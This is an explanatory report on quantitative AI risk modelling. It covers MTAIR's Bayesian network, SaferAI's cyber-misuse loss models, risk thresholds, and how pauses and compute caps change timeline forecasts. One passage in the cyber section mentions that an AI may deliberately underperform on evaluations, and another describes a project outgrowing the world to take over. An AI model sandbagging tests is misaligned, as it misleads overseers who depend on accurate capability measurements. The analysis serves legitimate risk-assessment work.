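The main benefit of rebuilding is that one uncertain question can affect several parts of the network. An important one is how hard it is to make an AI near human level slightly more intelligent. If this is easy, the timeline module gives more weight to the lower anchors and several routes become more likely to work, so HLMI tends to arrive earlier. In the takeoff module, the same answer implies that fewer breakthroughs remain, which makes a sudden jump in capability more likely. Each draw uses the same answer in both modules, so early arrival and abrupt takeoff tend to occur together without anyone specifying a correlation.

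The takeoff module uses both the arrival date and a record of whether computation or software was the last thing missing, which the date alone does not show. If it was computation, a jump in capability depends on whether a system with slightly too little computation is already almost as capable. If it was software, a jump depends on how much the final breakthrough adds.

A larger budget brings HLMI forward and also affects the concentration of power, because it shortens the lead that a project would need to take over by outgrowing the rest of the world. *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* describes this scenario, in which the leading project grows until it produces more than half of world output. Suppose the project's output doubles every three months and the rest of the economy stands still. A project that starts with 1% of world output needs 6.6 doublings, or about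 20 months, while one that starts with 0.1% needs ten doublings, or about 30 months.

The spread of dates matters in the safety part of the network, which compares the year when one programme's research becomes sufficient with the year when HLMI arrives. The programme can succeed only in draws where the research is sufficient before HLMI arrives. Another node allows for a late warning that brings in more researchers or money.

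### Short timelines as evidence

The project's arrows need not be causal. One arrow in the network runs from the arrival date to the number of breakthroughs still needed, because an early arrival is a sign that few breakthroughs were left. Causation runs the other way, since a lack of breakthroughs delays AI.

Suppose that "few" and "many" remaining breakthroughs are equally likely, and that HLMI has a 60% chance of arriving within ten years if few remain and a 20% chance if many do. In draws where it arrives within ten years, the probability that few remained is

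0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%.

In the other draws it is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or 33%. Importing the date and the number of breakthroughs as separate marginal distributions would give 50% in both cases.

The arrow would mislead anyone using the network to study a policy. If they modeled a government delaying HLMI beyond ten years, the network would lower the chance of few breakthroughs from 75% to 33% and make a jump in capability seem less likely for no good reason.

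The team answers the difficulty question with a naive Bayes classifier, using evidence from human evolution, machine learning, cultural history, the history of AI and the brain. The classifier treats each piece of evidence as independent once the answer is given, so it counts overlapping evidence more than once. Suppose easy and hard are equally likely at first, and two findings are each three times as likely if progress is easy. The classifier raises the probability of "easy" to 90%, but if the second finding merely repeats the first, the correct figure is 75%. Some double counting seems likely, because two of the project's arguments, that the human genome is small and that the cortex has a uniform structure, suggest that the brain has a simple design. Any such error would affect both the arrival date and takeoff.

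### When the type of AI is missing

Several later nodes depend on which route produces HLMI. Brain emulation may cause a sudden jump in capabilities, because an emulation that is 99% finished presumably has far less than 99% of the abilities of a finished one. The type of AI also affects how easily projects can copy each other's improvements, and so whether one pulls ahead. In the failure-modes part of the network, safety research is more likely to outpace capabilities if early HLMI imitates or emulates humans.

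However, only the inside view identifies a route. In each Monte Carlo draw, the program picks one of the three forecasting methods according to their weights. If it picks an outside-view method, the draw has a date but no type of AI. The team recognised the problem and asked readers for suggestions.

Filling the gap with each route's overall share of inside-view draws breaks the link between date and type. Suppose HLMI arrives in 2035 in half of the inside-view draws, always through deep learning. In the other half it arrives in 2075, through deep learning or brain emulation with equal probability. Emulation therefore produces HLMI in 25% of all inside-view draws. Now suppose the outside view gives 2035 a 20% chance and 2075 an 80% chance. Using the overall share would assign emulation to a quarter of the outside-view draws for 2035, although emulation never arrives that early in the inside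 view.

Matching each outside-view draw to an inside-view draw with the same date would avoid this. Emulation would then have a 0% chance in draws dated 2035 and a 50% chance in draws dated 2075, or 40% across all the outside-view draws. Matching assumes that the inside view is right about which routes go with which dates, even in draws where the program rejected the inside-view forecast.

The gap matters less for some outputs, such as the network's estimate of whether an intelligence explosion eventually happens. That estimate does not depend directly on which type comes first, because the team assumes that someone would eventually build any other type that could cause an explosion.

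### Earliest-of and all-of rules

Taking the earliest of several routes can bias the date. Suppose two routes would both succeed in 2040, but independent errors make each estimate equally likely to be 2030 or 2050. The earlier estimate is 2030 unless both are 2050, so it averages 2035, five years too early. If one route has two requirements with errors like these, its date is the later estimate, which averages 2045, five years too late.

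The MTAIR module uses both rules because each route has several requirements and the module takes the date of the earliest route. The team noted that the biases run in opposite directions, but was unsure which was larger and corrected neither. Extending the example shows that the biases need not cancel.

| Routes | Requirements per route | Average estimate when the true date is 2040 |
|---|---|---|
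| 1 | 1 | 2040 |
| 2 | 1 | 2035 |
| 1 | 2 | 2045 |
| 2 | 2 | 2041 |
| 7 | 2 | 2033 |

With seven equally promising routes, the net bias is clearly early. The real module is probably less biased, because its routes share a hardware forecast and several share anchors. If all the errors were identical, every row would average 2040. The number of routes would also matter less if deep learning were far ahead of the others, as it now seems to be.

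This is no reason to abandon the earliest-of rule. If 2030 and 2050 were real possibilities for each route, rather than errors in estimating a fixed date, 2035 would be the correct average for two independent routes. The modeller therefore needs to separate uncertainty about the world from estimation error, and to model the errors the routes share.

### Feedback that the network leaves out

The network is acyclic, so it handles feedback badly. The team acknowledged two omissions: AI may speed up economic growth before HLMI arrives, and hardware spending and hardware prices affect each other. A user can set the module to assume that early AI speeds up algorithmic progress, which raises the rate of improvement, but this setting does not grow as AI improves within a draw.

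Leaving out the effects of AI automation could matter a lot, since they more than halved the length of takeoff in Davidson's model. A timeline module without them will tend to give dates that are too late. It will also miss part of the link between early arrival and fast takeoff, because the same feedback contributes to both.

*Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* suggests a partial substitute. An expert could give one distribution for hardware progress if early AI accelerates economic growth and another if it doesn't. The network would then have a node for faster growth with an arrow to hardware progress, which preserves the dependence without creating a loop. Someone would still have to estimate the probability of faster growth separately.

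### How much the project quantified

The MTAIR network was mainly a map of arguments, and most of its numbers were still only planned. The team had yet to add the lognormal anchors and the base rates for the outside view. The takeoff module was meant to give a distribution for economic growth after HLMI, but the team had not decided how to count the breakthroughs that feed into it. They intended an "intermediate" number of breakthroughs to mean about as many as AI had already seen, perhaps three major paradigms and thirty smaller advances.

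Some calculations did work. A team member reported that they had built a dashboard where users could enter their own numbers and get updated results, but that they had not yet done much of the quantitative work or any formal expert elicitation.

When the elicitation post was published, the team had tried its methods internally but not with outside experts. In one exercise, called pile sorting, participants arrange cards with AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices. They do this before they are asked for any probabilities, because a forecast for HLMI is of little use if experts disagree about what the term means or reject the concept. The post also raises the possibility that the conceptual model will be more valuable than any quantitative estimates.

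The failure modes at the end of the network were also rough. The team thought the failure modes' logic was too binary. It left out recovery from a temporary loss of control, and a world with both aligned and misaligned systems. Better timeline inputs would not have fixed these problems.

The 2022 summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, describes an initial software implementation that can incorporate probability estimates, but its abstract gives no arrival date or probability of catastrophe. Analytica's *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?* calls the original analysis qualitative and says the next phase will attempt to quantify some elements. The model the project put online in 2023 followed Carlsmith's premises instead, and *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* mentions Cotra's anchors only as an example of an outside view on timelines.

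MTAIR therefore shows how a network could preserve the spread of a timeline forecast and its links to takeoff, but it doesn't show how much this would change an estimate of risk. This gap is common. Jackson and colleagues reported in September 2026 that most work on catastrophic AI risk remains primarily qualitative, and that both the structure of scenarios and key parameter values are contested.

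### Rebuilding or importing

Rebuilding makes the forecast's assumptions visible and lets people argue about them one at a time. The MTAIR team wanted to split expert views into "pieces that are each understandable, discussable and debatable". *A Model-based Approach* describes an encouraging precedent in California, where 22 organisations had argued for decades over what to do with old oil platforms. After analysts introduced an explicit model, 20 of the organisations agreed on a plan, which became law. The account comes from advocates of such models, and experts on oil platforms had far more evidence than anyone has about HLMI. Still, it shows that a model can help people locate a disagreement even when their goals differ at the start.

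Visible assumptions are also easier to correct. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) argues that Cotra's premises were impressively accurate but that the conclusion was twenty years too late. In a passage quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation, and attributes the error mainly to algorithmic progress, which they put at 30% a year when it was really 200%. At 30%, algorithms take almost nine years to become ten times as efficient, and at 200% they take about two. Someone with a rebuilt module could change this rate and update the dates and everything that depends on them, without having to go back to the source model as they would with an imported file of dates.

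The model is much harder to correct if its structure is wrong. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the computation required for AGI is the hard part of the problem, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. According to this reply, Kokotajlo's main improvement was to replace the anchors with his own estimates of the requirement. In the MTAIR module, five of the seven routes take their requirement from the anchors, so a modeller who accepted this criticism would have to rework most of the inside view. A modeller who had imported Cotra's distribution could replace it with a newer forecast.

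Even without such a dispute, a rebuilt module goes out of date as its source changes. In 2022, the year of MTAIR's summary report, Cotra moved the median forecast to about 2040. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* reviews criticisms of a single anchor and how much each would change that anchor. To stay current, a modeller would have to follow such revisions and criticisms for all five anchors and decide which still apply after MTAIR's own changes.

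Copying a method can also change it by accident. Cotra's anchors estimate the requirement for transformative AI, but the MTAIR module uses them for HLMI, which is a different milestone. The project's description of the deep learning requirement as a linear combination of the anchors is also ambiguous. Suppose one anchor gives 10³⁰ operations, another gives 10⁴⁰, and they have equal weight. If the weights are probabilities, as in Cotra's report, each requirement is 50% likely. If the modeller averages the two numbers, the requirement is 5 × 10³⁹, and the lower anchor has almost no influence. The module is meant to preserve the spread between the anchors, which is most of what Cotra's distribution expresses, but averaging would remove it.

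The work is also hard to divide among experts. The MTAIR team expected to need machine learning researchers, cognitive scientists and evolutionary biologists for different questions. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* points out that no single expert understands all the relevant factors, and that experts' answers are hard to combine because their implicit models often differ. Averaging their answers at each node, which the elicitation post mentions as an option, would lose the correlations between experts' opinions.

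For most risk models, importing complete draws is probably better than rebuilding the timeline model. If the file has columns for the budget, the computation required and the reason for arrival, the modeller can connect them to other parts of the network and get much of what MTAIR's shared questions were meant to provide. Rebuilding is worth the effort when the risk network depends on a question that the source model doesn't cover, such as how hard marginal gains in intelligence are. Even then, the modeller can rebuild just the part that the question affects. Before changing anything, the modeller can catch many copying errors by running that part with the source's original assumptions and comparing the percentiles.

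## Feeding capability levels into cyber risk networks

The main quantitative models of AI-enabled cyberattacks from 2025 and 2026 start from a capability level rather than an arrival date. They take a measure such as the hardest task an AI can solve in a security test, and estimate the damage if attackers had an AI that good. This suits cyber risk because AI already helps attackers, so there is no single milestone to wait for. But a modeller who wants a forecast still needs a timeline to estimate when AI will reach a given level.

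### From a test score to an annual loss

The most detailed models come from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Its method, set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, first sorts attacks by type of attacker, target and technique. This gives about 560 combinations. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, models nine of them, from amateur fraud to state espionage. The expected loss in each scenario is a product of four factors:

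annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

For example, 50 groups that each make 20 attempts a year, with a 4% chance of success and $500,000 of damage per success, would cause an expected loss of $20 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by 50%, the expected loss would rise about fivefold, to $101 million.

An attack has several steps that must all succeed, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of each step. Experts estimate each step's chance assuming that the previous step has succeeded.

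SaferAI first estimates the factors for a world without useful AI, using incident data and expert reviewers. To test the review, the modellers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, who disputed all three.

The modellers then link the factors to benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks. The cyber study uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software vulnerabilities. The modellers assign each factor to the more relevant benchmark, rank the tasks by difficulty and select five from each benchmark. For each task, they ask experts what value the factor would take if this were the hardest task the AI could solve in more than nine out of ten attempts. The answers form a table that converts capability into risk, and a modeller can interpolate between its rows.

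Collecting expert estimates takes a lot of work, because one scenario with ten factors and five tasks requires 50 estimates from each expert, in two rounds with a discussion in between. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented security specialists.

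Experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. Suppose an expert's best guess for a step is 40%, with 80% confidence that the true value is between 25% and 60%. The software looks for a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, that peaks near 40% and puts about 80% of its area in that range. For quantities such as dollars, it uses a related curve called PERT, whose mean is

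μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6,

where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely one.

Finally, for each Monte Carlo draw, the program picks one expert at random, samples every factor from that expert's curves and calculates the loss. This preserves correlations between an expert's answers, such as pessimism about several factors. The slider version of Carlsmith's argument lost these correlations because it sampled each premise separately.

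### What the cyber study found

The study reports two capability levels. "State of the art" describes the best AI of October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. "Saturated" describes an AI that reliably solves every task in both benchmarks. In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with state-of-the-art AI than without AI, and saturation raised the estimates further. None of the four factors contributed most to the increase in every scenario, so a network in which AI affected only the chance of success would leave out much of it.

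In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, state-of-the-art AI appeared to lower the risk. The simulated experts explained that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the drop came from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. Suppose a factor's most likely value without AI is 20, with possible values from 10 to 90. The PERT mean is 30. If a simulated expert thinks AI helps attackers slightly, and so raises the most likely value to 22 but gives a range of only 15 to 30, the mean falls by about a quarter, to about 22.

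In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the network multiplies the factors, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times as large. If the human experts are closer to the truth, the totals for the other eight scenarios could be far too low.

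The human estimates were not entirely consistent either. One expert gave a value with AI that was only a third of their value without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but it identifies one prediction that outsiders could test. In one scenario, attacks per group should rise enough for security companies to notice once AI saturates BountyBench.

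### Does one capability move every step?

In SaferAI's network, benchmark performance is an input node that can hold either a fixed score or a distribution. Both published settings use a fixed score, so their results are conditional on an assumed level of AI ability. A modeller who is unsure how capable AI will be needs a distribution.

When a network uses one AI capability level for every step of an attack, the steps' chances of success rise and fall together. Suppose an attack has five steps. Each step has a 50% chance of success with a weaker AI and an 80% chance with a stronger one, and the two AIs are equally likely. The whole attack then has a 3% chance of success with the weaker AI and a 33% chance with the stronger one. The average is 18% if the network draws the capability level once for the whole attack, but 12% if it draws the level separately for each step.

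| How the network draws capability | Chance that all five steps succeed |
|---|---|
| One draw for all five steps | 17.9% |
| One draw for three steps and another for two | 14.2% |
| A separate draw for each step | 11.6% |

The first row is correct if the same AI carries out every step. The second row shows what could happen if the modeller put separate distributions on the Cybench and BountyBench scores. An AI that is good at one is probably good at the other, so the modeller should draw both scores from a shared node for underlying capability.

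Some dependence between steps remains even when the score is fixed. Experts don't know how well test performance carries over to real attacks, and if it carries over well for one step, it probably does for the others. Drawing each step separately from an expert's curves loses this dependence.

SaferAI acknowledges that its model similarly omits a link between the number of attackers and the chance of success. More attackers would probably try if success were more likely, so leaving out this link makes the estimate of expected loss too low.

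SaferAI also notes that evaluations may underestimate an AI's capabilities, because testers may fail to elicit them fully or the AI may deliberately underperform. Either problem would bias every scenario in the same direction, and SaferAI expects that a node for this underestimation would have more influence than any other parameter. It mentions common-cause nodes and copulas as ways to represent dependence, but the cyber models don't use copulas, for simplicity.

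### A network for risk thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that AI has made cyber risk intolerable, so that governments and companies know when to respond, for example by restricting an AI's deployment. AI companies already publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but most are yes-or-no tests with vague terms such as "meaningful uplift".

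Their sample threshold is whether AI is changing attackers' methods faster than defenders can adapt, or is causing a sudden shift in the threat. They illustrate one part of it with a phishing network, which has nodes for the quality of AI-written text and for email filtering. The final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

This network represents AI capability as a probability distribution, because a single score would hide the uncertainty. A node might contain the probabilities that AI's work is at amateur, competent or expert level. Experts supply the first estimates, and the modeller treats each estimate as if it came from a small set of imaginary cases. For example, an estimate of 30% might count as 6 successes in 20 cases. If a real test then produces 6 successes in 10, the combined estimate is 12 out of 30, or 40%. With a larger imaginary sample, new evidence would change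 the expert's estimate less.

In this kind of network, one capability can also affect both attack and defence. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which AI-written phishing messages worked as well as those written by human experts, while an AI detected 97% of phishing messages with no false alarms. A network that links AI's language ability only to attack would therefore overstate the risk if defenders use AI too. SaferAI leaves such defensive responses out of its cyber models because it thinks attackers will probably adopt AI faster.

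However, the phishing network is only an illustration and doesn't estimate the probability of crossing the threshold. Jackson and colleagues conclude that no standard method exists for turning evaluation results into probabilities. SaferAI's table of expert answers is one attempt at such a method and could supply some of the missing numbers.

### The cost of modelling dependence

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson and colleagues, describes a workshop of 22 experts that brought the two approaches together. It finds that most current models assume their parameters are independent, an assumption that "is rarely justified". AI capabilities tend to improve together, so an AI that is useful for one part of an attack is probably useful for others.

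Modelling this dependence can be expensive. With n parameters, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2,

which is 10 for five parameters and 45 for ten. The paper gives this as a strong practical reason to keep models small. Each correlation is another number that somebody has to estimate, and if these numbers are very uncertain, adding them can defeat the purpose. Some participants also worried that a detailed model with poor data would look more accurate than it is.

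This objection is strongest if the modeller tries to estimate every pair separately. If the parameters are correlated only because they all depend on AI capability, ten numbers are enough. In the simplest version, each parameter i has a correlation aᵢ with capability, and the correlation between any two parameters is

rᵢⱼ = aᵢ × aⱼ.

If all ten factors have a correlation of 0.7 with capability, every pair has a correlation of 0.49. SaferAI's benchmark node works in a similar way. Experts estimate each factor at several capability levels, which is easier than stating correlations.

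The objection still applies to the dependence that remains once capability is known. A modeller could run the network once with these remaining correlations set to zero and once with them set to a high value. If the estimated risk barely changes, there is little reason to ask experts for more numbers.

### Turning a snapshot into a forecast

SaferAI's models cover a single year, and the workshop paper describes most current risk models as snapshots of a likely attack against fixed defences. To forecast losses over several years, a modeller needs the probability of each capability level in each year. The expected loss in year y is then

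L(y) = Σ P(c | y) × L(c),

where c is a capability level, P(c | y) is its probability in that year, and L(c) is the loss that the risk network gives for it. The numbers below are invented.

| Hardest task that AI can solve | Annual loss | Probability in 2027 | Probability in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medium task in the benchmark | $1 billion | 50% | 10% |
| The hardest task in the benchmark | $4 billion | 40% | 40% |
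| Tasks beyond the benchmark | Unknown | 10% | 50% |

If AI beyond the benchmark causes the same $4 billion loss as AI that just saturates it, the expected loss is $2.5 billion in 2027 and $3.7 billion in 2028. These are minimum estimates if greater capability never reduces losses. If the loss beyond the benchmark is $12 billion, the expected loss rises to $3.3 billion in 2027 and $7.7 billion in 2028. By 2028, the estimate depends mostly on the loss assumed for a capability level that no expert has assessed.

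### Linking a timeline to a benchmark

The probabilities in such a table could come from a timeline model, but the models described earlier forecast progress in coding and AI research, not cyberattacks. The time horizon, the measure behind the first version of the AI Futures Model, could link the two. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks it for cyber tasks. For comparison with humans, Cybench reports how long the fastest team took to solve each puzzle.

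Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI found the cyber time horizon was doubling about every four months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than even this faster trend predicted. If today's AI can solve tasks that take people one hour, and the next level in a risk network requires eight-hour tasks, reaching that level would take three doublings, or 24 months at the old rate and about 12 at the new one.

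The conversion is rough. AISI measured horizons at 50% and 80% reliability, while SaferAI's experts assumed an AI that succeeds more than 90% of the time, so the relevant horizon is shorter than the ones AISI measured. The fastest team in a competition may also be much quicker than a typical expert. AIs don't always master tasks in order of their difficulty for humans, and AISI calls time horizons inexact predictors of performance.

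A modeller could estimate how the cyber time horizon has grown with effective compute, then apply that relationship to each simulated future in the timeline model, adding some randomness because the relationship is imperfect. Futures with fast progress in AI research would then also have fast progress in cyber capability. Extrapolating the cyber trend alone would lose this connection to the rest of the timeline forecast.

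The modeller should also follow each simulated future across all years instead of drawing each year independently. Suppose cyber capability has a 30% chance of being above some dangerous level in 2027 and the same chance in 2028. If the same simulated futures are above that level in both years, the chance of being above it in at least one year is 30%. Independent draws would give 51%.

### When the benchmark runs out

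SaferAI's method requires benchmarks that AI has not yet saturated, but a forecast has to extend past the point of saturation. AISI's newest results show how soon saturation can happen, with success rates of nearly 100% on the longest tasks in AISI's limited test suite, according to Help Net Security.

A score near 100% also reveals little about further progress. Suppose a score follows the logistic curve

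score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

where x is the AI's capability minus the difficulty of the tasks. Raising x from 0 to 1 raises the score from 50% to 73%. Raising it from 4 to 5, an equal gain in capability, raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%. A network that used the score as its measure of capability would show risk levelling off when AI was still improving just as fast.

Forecasting x instead of the score avoids this. SaferAI plans to explore an underlying capability variable like x, which would combine evidence from several benchmarks. But experts would still have to estimate the risk at levels of x beyond the current tests, and the human experts' uncertainty already grew at the saturated level. Harder tests could give them something concrete to judge. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online discussion of the SaferAI models, a contributor to the project says its main limitation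 is probably its reliance on two benchmarks. The team is adding other indicators, including simulated computer networks for AI to attack.

Using a forecast would require two further adjustments. SaferAI assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, so a modeller would have to add the delay before they get it and the chance that safeguards stop them. Defences would also have to change from year to year. The workshop paper suggests separate nodes for successive years, with defenders responding to earlier attacks, but warns that this adds many uncertain parameters. Frequently replacing the snapshot would be simpler, though participants doubted that the field has enough resources to keep up.

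### How close published work has come

No published cyber risk network appears to take its capability levels from a timeline model. *Open Problems* discusses how to make risk models dynamic but doesn't describe a finished example.

A survey published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, provides a simpler starting point. It asked experts how likely a self-spreading cyberattack was to cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that a particular AI capability was widely available. Under the same assumption, expected annual damages rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and the experts had only fragmentary evidence for their answers.

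A modeller could turn this into a network with one input node for whether the capability is widely available. Suppose the chance of such an attack is 4% without the capability and 12% with it. If a timeline forecast gives a 50% chance that the capability is available, the overall chance of an attack is 8%. This works only if the experts gave the 4% on the assumption that the capability is unavailable. If their first answer already allowed for some chance that it is available, the calculation would count that chance twice.

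Forecasters can also skip the network and estimate losses directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public predicted financial losses from cybercrime, among other outcomes. Such forecasts are a useful check on a network's totals, but they include each person's own view of how fast AI will improve, and a modeller can't replace that view with a new timeline forecast.

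## Policies and evidence that change the timeline after the import

An imported forecast that matches its source exactly at import can still produce wrong answers later. This can happen if a user uses the risk network to evaluate a policy that would have changed the timeline model's inputs, or if new evidence bears on several imported variables at once. In either case, adjusting only the arrival date is usually a mistake.

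### A six-week delay worth two or three days

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He called the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he could extend it in January.

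Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that, in the AI Futures Project's modelling, the six-week pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The project thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Moving every arrival date six weeks later would overstate the modelled delay by a factor of 14 to 21.

The project's estimate assumes that pretraining stops for six weeks while research and development continue, which probably explains most of the gap. Researchers keep finding better algorithms during the pause, so the delayed training run starts from a better design and recovers much of the lost time. Pretraining may also matter less than it seems. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good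 enough for other kinds of further training to produce a Superhuman AI Researcher.

The two to three days cover only the pause. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic has also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That move would slow capabilities and directly improve the readiness of safety methods, so a risk network needs an arrow from the move to safety readiness that doesn't pass through the arrival date. A delay at one company postpones the world's first dangerous AI only if that company would have been the first to build it.

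Sampling noise can easily hide effects this small. Suppose arrival dates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, and a modeller runs 10,000 draws without the policy and 10,000 new ones with it. The difference between the two medians would typically be off by about 19 days. The modeller can avoid most of this noise by running the same draws with and without the policy and taking the difference for each draw.

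### Why each policy needs its own run

The toy timeline model from the first section shows why a fixed shift fails. In the table below, a compute limit holds the largest training run to a tenth of what it would have been, and a race makes supply grow tenfold every year in all four futures. Each cell gives the number of years until arrival, then the number of years takeoff lasts.

| Operations required | Time for supply to grow tenfold | No policy | Compute limit | Race |
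|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ | 1 year | 2, then 1 | 3, then 1 | 2, then 1 |
| 10²⁹ | 2 years | 4, then 2 | 6, then 2 | 2, then 1 |
| 10³¹ | 1 year | 4, then 1 | 5, then 1 | 4, then 1 |
| 10³¹ | 2 years | 8, then 2 | 10, then 2 | 4, then 1 |

The limit delays arrival by one year in half the futures and by two years in the other half. The race brings arrival forward by zero to four years. The race also makes every takeoff last one year, so the correlation between arrival date and takeoff duration disappears. A network that had imported this correlation would still contain it, even though its cause no longer varies.

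Real policy proposals would also change the takeoff. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model for AI research, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day period. The first two columns of delays below are medians from Lifland, who assumes that the waiting period applies throughout takeoff. The last column is from Gould and Bostock, who used the same project's takeoff model.

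| Waiting period | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 in the first two columns) | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

The delay grows from one milestone to the next, so the policy lengthens the takeoff. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay doesn't grow more because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

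A temporary pause can shorten the later part of takeoff. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company whose computing power keeps growing during a pause, so it passes later milestones faster once work resumes. The next milestone is delayed by the full length of the pause, but the end of takeoff is delayed by less. In the paper's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total hazard during the wait and removes 0.201 afterwards. Because the chance of survival is e^(−H), where H is the total hazard, the net reduction multiplies that chance by about 1.19. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the company has a more dangerous model during the wait.

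This catching up depends on what companies accumulate during the restriction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies could go on discovering algorithms they aren't allowed to use in training, then return to something close to the original trend once the limit was lifted or broken. They still favour the proposal because the benefit of the extra time may outweigh the harm from the later burst of progress. A network that includes such a policy needs to represent when it starts, how long it lasts and how it ends.

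A policy's effect can also depend heavily on how long takeoff lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading AI developer and a follower. If both keep to a 24-month pause, the chance of catastrophe is 6.7% when a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and 26.1% when it would last 36 months. In both cases, the leader can pause alone for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it, but these results match partly because the paper fits both versions to the same catch-up time. An analyst estimating the effect of the mutual pause should therefore calculate it separately for each draw of takeoff duration.

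Policies that sound similar can change different parts of the source model. Gan finds that giving safety research more computing power leaves capability dates unchanged if the power comes from serving customers, but delays them if it comes from capability research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose letting companies use at most 15% of their computing power for capability research. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Their example company uses 64%, so it would lose about three-quarters of its computing power for capability research at once. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) think caps slow progress immediately while waiting periods help more in the long term, and would ideally combine them. A modeller should run the combination as a separate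 case, because the two delays may not add up.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that slowing US companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to imitate and weaker algorithms to steal. A network that delays the US but leaves China's forecast unchanged would therefore overestimate how quickly China would catch up.

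### Replacing the source with a fast approximation

Rerunning a timeline model for every policy, at every strength and start date, can take too long for an interactive risk model. Modellers usually use an emulator instead, which is a simple formula that approximates the timeline model's results. To build one, they run the timeline model at a limited number of settings that cover the range of interest, fit the formula to the results and check it against runs left out of the fit.

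Gould and Bostock's two results are enough to build a crude emulator. For a 30-day wait, a straight line through them gives a delay of 68 days and a power curve gives 70. For a one-year wait, the line gives 716 days and the curve gives 576. Both fit the published runs perfectly, so those runs can't be used to choose between them. An emulator is much safer to use between the settings the modeller has tested than beyond them.

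A risk network also needs more than the median delay. The emulator should take each draw's parameters and the policy as inputs, and return the new arrival date and takeoff duration together. Separate formulas for the date and takeoff are fine if both use the same draw's parameters. Any random error added to the formulas should keep the correlation between the original errors.

A simpler timeline model could also serve as an emulator. METR found that the AI Futures Model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification, but that finding concerns the forecast without a policy. In METR's equations, a better algorithm raises effective compute as soon as someone finds it, with no training run in between, so the equations cannot represent a pause in pretraining. An emulator has to keep the parts of the source model that the policy changes, even if they barely affect the original forecast.

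### Observing an early arrival and causing one

Learning that AI will arrive early and making it arrive early can have different effects on risk. In the earlier example with easy and hard AGI, observing that AGI arrived in 5 years tells us that it was easy, so the risk is 50%.

Now suppose a government spends enough to make AGI arrive in five years however hard it is. The arrival date is then not evidence of difficulty, so the chance that AGI is easy stays at 50%. If AGI is hard and the spending doesn't affect takeoff, takeoff still lasts five years and the risk is 12.5%. The average risk across the easy and hard cases is 31.3%.

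| Arrival | Risk if someone observes it | Risk if a policy causes it |
|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | 50% | 31.3% |
| In 25 years | 3.1% | 7.8% |

A policy that delays arrival from 5 to 25 years lowers the risk by 23.4 percentage points. The first column shows a drop of 46.9 points, twice the policy's effect, because it also reflects how easy AGI is to build. Easy AGI tends to arrive early and take off quickly, and a delay doesn't make it any harder to build.

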